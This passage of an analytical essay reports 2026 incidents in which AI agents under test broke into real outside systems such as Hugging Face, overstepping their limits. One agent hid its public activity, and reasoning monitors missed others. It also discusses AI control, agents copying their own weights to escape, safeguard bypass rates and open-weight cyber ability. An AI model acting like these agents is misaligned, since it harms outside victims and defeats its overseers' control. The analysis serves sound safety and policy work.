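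AISI is unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. Some prompts contained a mistake that led agents to believe the task had no legitimate solution. But agents also overstepped in other runs, including some in which they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The agents had no instruction to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had assumed that models with alignment training didn't need one.

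### An alignment failure or a security failure?

People who work on AI safety have mostly interpreted the incidents as an alignment failure that will worsen as models become more capable. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) considered the findings even closer to "exactly what has been predicted" than he had expected. One of the three investigators, giving a personal opinion on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the case a major warning shot and possibly the last.

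The agents' motives in the OpenAI incident strongly support the argument that better containment alone is not enough. The agents knew that they were exceeding their task and continued anyway, and training had at times rewarded similar behaviour. Better containment would not have changed that, and it would also have had to withstand agents that could find previously unknown flaws. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The AISI case also supports the argument, because there was no barrier to strengthen. The agent had internet access for a legitimate reason, as many useful agents do.

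Monitoring may also miss such incidents. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because, based on that reasoning, they also classified the environment as simulated. A model that learned to keep its plans out of its written reasoning would be even harder to catch.

Many security professionals say the incidents happened because the companies neglected basic precautions. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that the OpenAI breach was more about containment than about the attacker, and that fundamentals the industry has relied on for three decades still decide the outcome. Sophos sells security products, so this conclusion suits its business, but a good deal of evidence supports it. OpenAI's staff saw the activity in June and let it continue.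 OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. Claude used basic methods to break in, and the two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI had improved its monitors with the incident in mind. The security explanation also does little to account for why some agents declined to take part while hundreds of others on the same computers took part.

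Evidence is mixed on whether the alignment problem grows with capability. It seems to have done so at OpenAI, where later models persisted in situations where earlier ones gave up. At Anthropic, newer models did better in a simulated test modelled on the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found some evidence that additional alignment training explains the improvement. Capability and good behaviour can evidently rise together, although 30 per cent is still alarming for a model with access to hacking tools.

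### Kapoor and Narayanan's middle position

In September, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) tried to reconcile the views of security professionals and the AI safety community in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They are known for arguing for treating AI as a normal technology that people can govern with familiar institutions. They agree with security professionals that OpenAI failed to take adequate precautions and that the incidents are primarily a security problem, but they also agree with the safety community that new technical and policy measures are urgently needed.

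Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish alignment, which tries to make a model less inclined to overstep, from control, which limits what the model can reach and monitors what it does in case it tries anyway. They think an extra dollar will achieve more if it is spent on control. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but they do not think the methods of the past 30 years will be enough for future agents. They want research on better methods, work to turn existing research into usable tools, and changes inside companies so that staff use those tools. They also want the law to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do.

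They reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. They think society should identify particular dangers and defend against each, including cyberattacks, which are urgent because agents can carry them out without human help. They are also somewhat reassured that the behaviour became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces.

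The evidence does not fully support the reassurance about hidden traces. METR and Redwood found that the agents very rarely reasoned about evading people and focused mainly on the grader. If the agents were hardly trying to hide from people, their failure to do so is weak evidence that they couldn't. AISI's agent did try to hide, editing its public activity when somebody challenged it.

Kapoor and Narayanan's recommendation of control is better supported. A large enough cut in either propensity or the chance that containment fails would have prevented the July breach. A company can cut off a test network in an afternoon, whereas Anthropic looked for the cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not identify a single cause. But companies may not take such measures. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they were too confident that developers would take basic precautions and paid too little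 attention to accidents during development and testing.

### What the incidents show about propensity

The incidents show that current models will sometimes attack real outsiders without being instructed to. They can't be used to estimate a general rate, because the rate varies enormously with the circumstances.

AISI's test comes closest to directly measuring how often models overstep their limits. Every run had internet access, so the test could reveal attempts that a sealed environment would have hidden. Models overstepped in ten runs. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one of these, so it overstepped in 1 of its 35 runs (3 per cent) and Mythos 5 in 9 of 43 (21 per cent). These numbers are small, and the test was faulty. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

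If the "tens of thousands" of OpenAI agents on ExploitGym numbered at least 20,000, at most 6 per cent used the message board and at most 3.5 per cent joined the attack. But nearly all the agents using the board at the height of the attack joined in. An agent's propensity to attack evidently depended on what other agents were doing, which a test that runs one agent at a time would miss. It also depended on the software and instructions around the model. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products.

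That last result is the best reason to doubt that ordinary users face anything like these rates. However, it comes from OpenAI's own tests of behaviour the company had just discovered, and a rare event could still happen often across a billion users. In the summer, AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. In October, Anthropic disclosed cases from its internal use, though they were much less serious than the July break-ins.

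Anthropic's figures are also uncertain because, in its replication tests, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Such models may behave better in reality, but this is not a safe assumption. Mythos 5 also concluded that it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet.

According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents to learn how common such behaviour is. It also recommends experiments that remove parts of the training data to see which parts caused the behaviour. METR did neither during its six days at OpenAI.

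### Whether "loss of control" is the right name

Anthropic at first resisted terms as strong as "loss of control". In August, according to TechSpot, it still referred to a "failure of operational security", but admitted that its models were not "perfectly aligned". In its own August post, OpenAI described "real loss of control" as something more capable models could cause. Kapoor and Narayanan use "loss of control" in their title for incidents they consider far from serious harm.

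The July breach meets the definition of loss of control. ExploitGym's instructions allowed agents to use only one specified flaw in each target, so the attack on Hugging Face was clearly outside the limits. OpenAI also did not stop it promptly. Its agents regained internet access on 8 July, but the company did not begin shutting down the evaluation until 19 July. By then, the harm to Hugging Face had already ended because Hugging Face had locked the agents out and many of them had been terminated for unexplained reasons.

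Anthropic's incidents fit the definition less clearly because Claude crossed limits that its testers had assumed but not written into the prompts. However, nobody stopped the runs, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and Anthropic did not discover the January case until August. A contractor who broke into the wrong company on such loose instructions would still be in serious trouble, and Opus 4.7 had identified the company as real.

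Whether AISI lost control depends on whether "promptly" is measured from the start of the harmful act or from its detection. The institute ended every run within about an hour of its alarm, which was prompt. But the alarm came on 28 July, and the agents had been acting against outsiders since 25 July. If "promptly" means soon after the harmful act begins, AISI lost control for up to three days. Measuring from detection would make almost any incident look controlled, even one that went unnoticed for a long time.

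## What openly released models add to attackers' abilities

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed that assessors look at marginal risk, the harm that releasing a model adds beyond what attackers could already do with existing tools, including closed models and older technology such as web search. A count of all attacks that involve an open-weight model would exaggerate the effect of its release. Criminals broke into computers for decades without AI, and some of the attackers who used the model would have succeeded without it.

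The method of Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues starts from a specific threat. The assessor estimates how serious the threat would be without open models and how well existing defences cope with it, then looks for evidence that open models make it worse. Finally, the assessor considers how easily defenders could respond and states the assumptions behind the estimate. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research on cyberattacks, bioweapons and other misuse was too weak to establish how much open models added to the risk.

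Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year to break into companies and succeed in 2 per cent of them. A developer then publishes a model that raises the success rate to 3 per cent. Successful attacks rise from 20 to 30, so the release adds 10. If all 30 successful attackers used the model, a newspaper could accurately report 30 AI-assisted break-ins, but about 20 would have happened without it.

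The example assumes a fixed number of attempts, but a cheap model might let attackers make more. If they make 3,000 attempts at the higher rate, 90 succeed and the release adds 70 break-ins. The number added also depends on what attackers already have. If an older open-weight model had already raised the success rate to 2.8 per cent, the new one would add only two break-ins at the original number of attempts. If ten developers in turn each published a model that added two, each could truthfully say that its release made little difference, yet together they would have doubled the number of break-ins. Marginal risk is therefore more useful for judging a single release than for judging a general policy of releasing models.

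Nobody can observe how often real criminals succeed with and without a given model, so researchers test the models instead, usually by comparing open ones with the best closed ones. These comparisons measure the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. Defenders can use the lag to estimate how long they have before anyone can download an ability now available only through a company's service. The lag doesn't measure marginal risk, because most criminals couldn't use the best closed models anyway. To assess marginal risk, it is more useful to compare a new open model with older open models and with whatever attackers can get from closed services despite the safeguards.

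### How far open models lag behind closed ones

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is the UK institute's first public estimate of the lag. AISI tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on 70 narrow tasks. Eighteen of these suit a technically trained person with little security experience, 25 call for one to three years in the field, 19 for three to ten years, and 8 for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

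AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each run had a limit of 100 million tokens.

A separate US assessment, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), relies mainly on two benchmarks. The first, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 along with the patch, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns points for each stage it reaches, from triggering the flaw to running arbitrary code on the machine. The second consists of 285 difficult hacking puzzles.

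In October, the research group Epoch AI published an estimate for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, based on its own index of cyber ability. Barry reports the estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber tests combined | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
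| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | none tested; it did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, Epoch AI's index | best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI summarises its results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This understates V4-Pro's lag on the range, where it fell short of Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the strongest at hacking even when it was new. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also can't tell why GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The model may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or been unable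 to keep a long plan going.

The lag has probably shortened since 2025, but it is unclear by how much. The two AISI estimates cover different models and meet at six to seven months, where Epoch AI's later figure also falls. Closed models also made an unusually large jump in April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared, and AISI warns that its July result does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on general benchmarks.

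A short lag can still mean a wide gap in ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 only four months behind in cyber ability, but it earned 21 per cent of the points on ExploitBench, compared with 57 per cent for Mythos Preview and 41 per cent for GPT-5.5. It solved 39 per cent of the hacking puzzles, while Mythos Preview solved 66 per cent and GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent. CAISI switched off the closed models' filters for these tests. The public version of GPT-5.5 has filters, so an attacker may get less help from it than from a weaker open model.

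The next open-weight model narrowed the gap within a month. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the British and American institutes tested it together before Moonshot released the weights. According to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, the two most reliable in six and seven runs out of ten.

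K3 was much weaker at building exploits. It did not get as far as running code of its choice on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, whereas the leading closed models managed this on an average of 20. K3 would have been little help to an attacker who needed a new exploit for well-built software, but more help to one who wanted to move through a badly maintained network.

### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

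Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3's ability to build complete exploits with that of Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had restricted in April. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports the main results. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. On a second test, which requires taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4 of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview at 6, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded at none.

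GLM-5.2's score of zero matters more for marginal risk than GLM-5.3's near-tie with Mythos Preview. Criminals could already download GLM-5.2, so GLM-5.3 adds roughly the difference between the two. Four successes are few, and GLM-5.3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 per cent. But Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, also found a large improvement. It assessed GLM-5.3 in October and found its ability to develop exploits more than double its predecessor's, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

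A success rate of about one in eight attempts understates what a patient attacker could do, because attackers can try again and need only one exploit that works. In an earlier run of the same benchmark, described in Anthropic's *exploit evals*, Mythos Preview eventually achieved full control on 21 of the 41 flaws. At that time, only one other model on the scoreboard had achieved full control, on two flaws, and only with specialised software that its owner had not published.

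Anthropic competes with Z.ai and so had an interest in this result, but Z.ai's own figures largely support it. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 a score of 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2 per cent. The two set-ups differ, so the scores may be close partly by luck.

The choice of comparison favours Anthropic's argument. GLM-5.3 had caught up with the closed models of April, but by September Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos 5, which Z.ai used for its own comparison. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Mythos 5 at finding and confirming flaws (84.5 per cent against 83.8 on CyberGym) but far behind at turning them into attacks, where Mythos 5 scored 78.0 per cent on ExploitBench. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247.

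The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks modelled on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three of them at least once and never finished the other ten. In the three it completed, it moved between machines, repaired its own scripts and extracted the target data. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

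Irregular also found a reason to distrust some scores for finding flaws. Its researchers planted flaws in well-known open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the code. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted flaw as a change, without being good at finding natural flaws. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so the problem affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between open and closed models.

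Memorised code can't explain the results of two browser experiments with GLM-5.3, because the flaws were new. An Anthropic researcher set the model to work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour of their own time on it. According to Vonk, the model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Epoch AI separately used GLM-5.3 to build a Firefox exploit with the same effect. These are single successes by skilled teams, so they show that the model can do such work but provide little evidence of how often it would succeed.

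Safeguards did little to limit any of this. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple methods, which failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Training had led the earlier GLM-5.2 to refuse requests that sounded criminal, but not the work itself. When CAISI sent it 30 openly malicious requests, it refused most of them, and publicly known tricks for getting round refusals often made its answers less useful. But it refused none of ten exploit-development tasks.

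The bypass rate matters only for the least determined users. More determined users can remove GLM-5.3's refusals altogether, which Vonk says costs about $1,200. A ransomware gang can easily afford that, but the cost may deter a casual attacker.

### From a download to a successful attack

A person who downloads a capable model still needs computers to run it, software that connects it to tools, enough skill to direct it, and an unpatched target. In an April post on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert based an argument on the first two requirements. He guessed that a model like Mythos might have 8 trillion weights and need about 100 Nvidia H100 chips, costing around $10,000 a day. Far fewer people could afford that than could download the files. Lambert concluded that such models would give the best attackers better tools but would not be "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet".

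Lambert warned that these figures were rough. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that reached the level of Mythos Preview, has 753 billion weights, less than a tenth of his guess. CAISI ran the model's predecessor in a format that stores each weight in one byte. In that format, GLM-5.3 would take up about 753 gigabytes and need at least ten H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. At Lambert's implied price of $100 per chip per day, ten chips would cost about $1,000 a day. The most compressed version would fit on three chips, for about $300 a day, though compression tends to make a model less capable. Z.ai has also released the weights of a smaller model, which has 320 billion, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

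Attackers also don't need to rent the chips for long. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a full 100-million-token run on its range costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. On narrow tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker who wants privacy would have to run the model on rented machines and might pay more. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that security researchers were already worried about how cheap such abilities were becoming. Organised criminals can now afford the computing cost that Lambert relied on as a barrier in April, though it may still keep out amateurs.

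Lambert also welcomed the delay before open models matched closed ones, which the April post put at 6 to 18 months. GLM-5.3 took less than five months to match Mythos Preview on exploits. Lambert had allowed for something like this, expecting open models to fall behind in general ability but stay closer in work that involves code. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit that expectation, placing the model six months behind in overall ability and four in hacking.

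Supporting software has not proved much of an obstacle. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it thinks its results slightly underestimate what they can do. However, its staff are specialists with evaluation software they have developed over several years, and a criminal would have to assemble something comparable from public tools.

It is harder to assess how far the models make up for a lack of skill. The Anthropic researcher spent under an hour supervising GLM-5.3, which suggests that an expert can now get much more done in a day. It doesn't show that a beginner could get the same result, because the researcher knew what to ask for and could recognise a working exploit. The institutes and companies ran these evaluations themselves. A trial that gave some novices the model and others only a search engine would come closer to measuring marginal risk.

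Lambert treats the obstacles as filters, each of which stops some attackers. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, looks at the criminal economy as a whole and reaches a more worrying conclusion. Criminals already specialise. Some sell access to networks they have broken into, while others sell malicious software or move the money. Saxe thinks that most of this economy has no single bottleneck for AI to remove, but that privately run agents could speed it up by helping with many tasks at once. A criminal could supervise a team of agents as they break into a network, stay there and spread through it.

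Suppose an attack has five stages and an attacker has an even chance of getting through each, so about 3 per cent of attacks succeed. A model that raises the chance at only one stage to 90 per cent lifts the overall success rate to just under 6 per cent, while a model that raises it to 70 per cent at every stage lifts the overall rate to about 17 per cent. If Saxe is right about how criminals work, a test of exploit-building alone could miss most of what an open model adds, and GLM-5.2 might have mattered more than its modest ExploitBench score suggests.

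The ranges test several stages of an attack together, but they leave out some of the hardest parts. The Last Ones starts after the attacker has already got into the network. The network is undefended and contains a planted route to the goal, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI / CAISI therefore conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks when somebody directs it and provides the initial access. Many real organisations have networks like this, and criminals can buy the initial access from the brokers Saxe describes. The conclusion does not extend to a large bank with a security team on duty.

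Defenders may also have less time to install patches. In ExploitBench the model starts from the patch, as an attacker targeting unpatched machines would, and GLM-5.3 sometimes turned the patch into a complete exploit. A commentary in Lawfare concludes that governments should put more effort into tightening cybersecurity and less into keeping models out of the wrong hands.

### Whether attacks followed

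In early October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert wrote that there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert also claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview in April. Lambert expected more security incidents in that case, but as an acceleration of an existing trend. People who feared open-weight models had in effect made a testable prediction that such models would cripple computer infrastructure on an unprecedented scale, and Lambert thought they would be wrong.

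Critics objected that nobody serious had predicted a catastrophe, so Lambert checked. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos Preview in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had written more cautiously that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert could fairly criticize Wiblin's prediction, but Anthropic's is so vague that almost any outcome would be consistent with it.

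The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are also weak evidence of what would have happened if attackers had had Mythos Preview in April. By the end of August, selected defenders had been using that model to find flaws for more than four months. In April, those flaws were still unknown and unrepaired. If this head start worked as Anthropic intended, it would have produced the quiet that Lambert observed. The same quiet would follow if the danger had been exaggerated from the start, so it doesn't establish which explanation is right.

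Lambert's second post appeared on 30 October, nine days after the emergency patches for the PHP flaws that security professionals call PHP2Shell. Word of the flaws leaked before the patches were ready, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had no reports of mass exploitation.

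PHP2Shell is weak evidence about open-weight models in particular. The Next Web reported that month that the researchers who found the flaws used models from OpenAI and Google. An attacker with GLM-5.3 could still have tried to work out an exploit from the patches. Judging by the October reports, either organisations patched in time or attackers failed to exploit the flaws on a large scale.

Lambert mentions other trouble from the same weeks. GitLab, a platform where companies store their code, disclosed critical flaws. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance stopped withdrawals amid suspicion that hackers had stolen billions. Lambert gives the Binance case little weight because thieves robbed cryptocurrency companies long before AI could help them. The Wall Street Journal reported that specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain, which Lambert took as a sign that the system was working.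 None of these accounts traces an attack to an open-weight model.

Google's count of exploited vulnerabilities rose by about two-thirds per month in 2026, but it doesn't show what openly released models added to attackers' abilities. The count covers the first eight months of the year. GLM-5.3 did not cause the rise, because its weights came out only three days before the end of August. GLM-5.2 was available for the last two and a half months of the period and could have contributed, but an eight-month total can't show whether it did.

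By the end of October, Lambert was less confident. In the second post, Lambert largely stood by the first but admitted to being nervous about it and said that "fine" needed a clearer definition. Lambert now expected a forced and expensive change in how companies maintain software, and gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had described a new period of instability without predicting collapse. Lambert still thought people would muddle through and keep public infrastructure running. Lambert had forecast an acceleration all along, so this position changed less than it first appears. The main change was conceding that the acceleration might be very unpleasant.

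### Why investigators can rarely name the model

Investigators usually identify human attackers from the servers they use, the tools they have used before, or where the money went. They have much less evidence for identifying a model. A command from GLM-5.3 looks the same to the victim as one from Claude or a person, and the victim never sees the instructions the attacker gave the model.

When attackers use a closed model, its developer has records of what they asked. Anthropic used such records to publish reports on criminals and spies who had used Claude, including one on what Saxe cites as the first espionage campaign run largely by AI. If attackers run an open model on their own machines, only they have the records. Public reports will therefore describe more misuse of closed models than of open ones, even if attackers use both equally.

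Hugging Face couldn't tell which model had carried out the July breach until the model's developer, OpenAI, came forward. If a criminal had been running an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, nobody would have had a reason to come forward, and Hugging Face might still not know which model was responsible.

Assessors can avoid the problem of attribution by tracking the total number of successful attacks, but this method detects only large changes. In the example of 1,000 attempts, the new model raised successes from 20 to 30. Even without a new model, the total would commonly vary from 20 by four or five by chance, so a rise to 30 would suggest an effect but not prove one. If victims disclosed only one attack in five, the public would see about 6 attacks instead of 4, a difference too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. If the model had raised successes to 200, the public would see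 about 40, a clear increase over 4.

The lack of visible disaster in the autumn of 2026 is good evidence against the most extreme forecasts, in which criminals quickly use a model like Mythos Preview to bring down large parts of the internet. It does little to rule out a 50% increase in attacks, which would still mean many more locked hospital records.

Harm from a new model may also take time to become visible, because criminals have to learn to use the model and build tools around it, intruders can stay hidden in a network for months, and victims may take longer still to publish what happened. Suppose someone gives even odds that GLM-5.3 will cause serious harm. The chance of seeing no clear sign in the first five weeks might be 80 per cent if it will and 95 per cent if it won't. Five quiet weeks should then lower the estimate of serious harm only from 50 to 46 per cent. If the quiet lasts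 a year, and the two chances have by then fallen to 30 and 90 per cent, the estimate should drop to 25 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but any reasonable ones would make Lambert's first month much less informative than a full year.

Police could provide firmer evidence if they seized attackers' computers and found a model's weights on them, along with a record of the attackers' prompts. Such investigations often take years, and by then criminals will probably have moved on to newer models.

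## Cases that fall between the two threats

Investigators can classify an incident once they know whose agent was involved and what its operator wanted, but a victim usually knows neither at first. Some incidents remain hard to classify even once the facts are known, because the answers to the four questions point to different threats or change during the incident.

### The Hugging Face breach as its victim saw it

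In the days after the July intrusion, Hugging Face could not say whose goal the intruder served or who held the weights of the model behind it. Its staff could stop the intruder on their own servers, but they couldn't tell whether it would come back because they didn't know who could stop it at the source.

Hugging Face did not need those answers to contain the attack. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and informed law enforcement. The same steps would have made sense against a criminal gang. Because the intruder had spread through its systems over a weekend, the company also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day.

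Which model was used mattered more for the investigation. Commercial models blocked the analysis, so the staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Fortune (2026) reports that this decision attracted even more attention than the attack. With GLM-5.2, they finished in hours what usually takes days, and the stolen credentials in the attack log stayed on the company's own machines. Forrester, a research and consulting firm, observed that the attacker had worked with reduced safeguards and the defender with restrictive ones. It advises companies to test a model they can run themselves before an attack. Hugging Face gives the same advice, but says this is not an argument against safeguards on commercial services.

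A company that can't afford the hardware to run a model could register in advance for a developer's less restricted service. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to such a programme, but only after the breach. Registration is cheaper, but it means sending live credentials to an outside firm during an emergency and trusting that the firm's filters won't block them.

The two companies needed both sets of records to identify the intruder. Hugging Face's evidence contained the address of one of OpenAI's internal services and an outside storage account that OpenAI had also found in its own investigation. Another company that suspects an AI agent could likewise send the main developers the account names and addresses it has found and ask each to search its logs. A developer that recognises its own agent can shut it down. If no developer recognises the agent, an open-weight model becomes more likely, although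 a developer might have missed its own agent, as OpenAI did for more than a week.

For five days in July, an open-weight model was one of the two proposed explanations for the attack on Hugging Face, and the best open-weight models were Chinese. A wrong guess could have had serious consequences. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, thought that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

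Even a victim with good evidence can misjudge the intruder's goal. Hugging Face's staff recovered many of the agents' own logs, and the company's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026; summary quoted by Schneier) explains the whole intrusion as an attempt to steal test solutions. But METR and Redwood later found that most of the agents they examined were mainly interested in the grader. The breach is a loss of control under either explanation, but a defender needs the right one to predict what an intruder will go after next.

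### A closed model in criminal hands

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal group that Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. The group stole one victim's keys to AI services and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, which it compromised. It also took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from a technology provider. One affiliate used AI agents to do nearly all the work of stealing data belonging to about 200 customers of a software company.

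Under the four questions, this is misuse of a closed model. The attacks served the criminals' goals, and Anthropic held the weights and could cut the criminals off, which it did. But the key was stolen, so its rightful owner could also have cancelled it. The theft also makes enforcement more awkward, because the account that appears to be attacking people belongs to a victim. Three weeks is a long time given that, as Anthropic reports, one of the group's thefts took only hours from first access to bulk copying of data.

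A highly automated attack is still misuse, not loss of control, if the agents do what their operator wants. Anthropic also describes a Russian-speaking spy whose agents handled most of an espionage campaign against Ukrainian and other European targets, while the spy mainly adjusted their instructions. In most of the cyber operations Anthropic describes, AI carried out or coordinated the steps, and people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. An assessor who classified incidents by how independently the agent worked would group this campaign with the July breach, even though the agent in that breach did not do what its operator wanted.

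A model can also be misused when it serves its user poorly. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports that Claude frequently overstated its findings to the attackers and occasionally made up data. This was a nuisance for them, but Claude didn't go beyond what they had allowed it to do, so it remained under their control.

The attackers in such reports may not be the most capable. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models to avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

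### Stolen weights

Someone who steals the weights of a closed model can use it indefinitely, whereas a stolen key works only until somebody cancels it. The thief gains the same access that an open-weight release would give, but defenders still can't download a copy to test their own systems, and the developer may not know that the theft has happened. A government that stole a model would probably keep it to itself, which would limit the number of attackers but also deprive potential victims of the warning that a public release gives.

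Stealing a closed model's weights changes the answers to all four questions except whose goal the attack serves. The thief also no longer has to wait for open-weight models to match its capabilities. An assessor who rates a closed model as safe because of its filters is assuming that its weights won't be stolen.

In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. This is the best-known leak of a major developer's weights, and it did not involve breaking into Meta's servers. Every additional copy of a model's weights creates another chance for such a leak. After the July breach, OpenAI moved the weights of its research model into restricted storage, removed the copies from where researchers had kept them, and began changing the encryption keys.

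An AI agent could also steal its own weights. In July, OpenAI's agents gained access to a research cluster. If an agent with that kind of access copied its weights to an outside machine, the developer could no longer end the loss of control by switching off the test, and anyone who found the copy could misuse it.

Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without taking its weights, by collecting large numbers of its answers and training their own model on them. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies it competes with, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of doing this with Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). A developer can close the accounts involved but can't get the answers back. Moonshot and DeepSeek both publish weights, so anyone could end up able to download abilities copied this way. Training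 on copied answers gives only a partial imitation, so this is a much smaller exposure than theft of the weights.

### Agents built on open-weight models

When an agent built on an open-weight model escapes, only the firm running it can stop it, and a small firm may have no monitoring or security team.

An escaped agent could also be harder to stop if it runs on an open-weight model. An agent that runs on a closed model stops when the developer stops serving the model, unless somebody has stolen the weights. With an open-weight model, the agent could download another copy from a public website and start it on any sufficiently powerful machine it had broken into. Shutting down the original would then not stop the copy. The best-documented escapes of 2026 all involved closed models, so this is still a forecast.

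Many safety researchers have regarded loss of control as mainly a problem for the leading AI companies. Those companies have the most capable models, so dangerous behaviour should appear there first, and the world should hear of it before open models catch up. The argument against this view dates from early 2025 and has five premises:

1. AI companies may not report what they find. They are under commercial pressure, and even the strongest of their published commitments covered models they had released, not those still in development.
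2. Nobody has agreed on what would count as an alarm. Experiments in 2024 in which models deceived their overseers or tampered with their own rewards left researchers divided.
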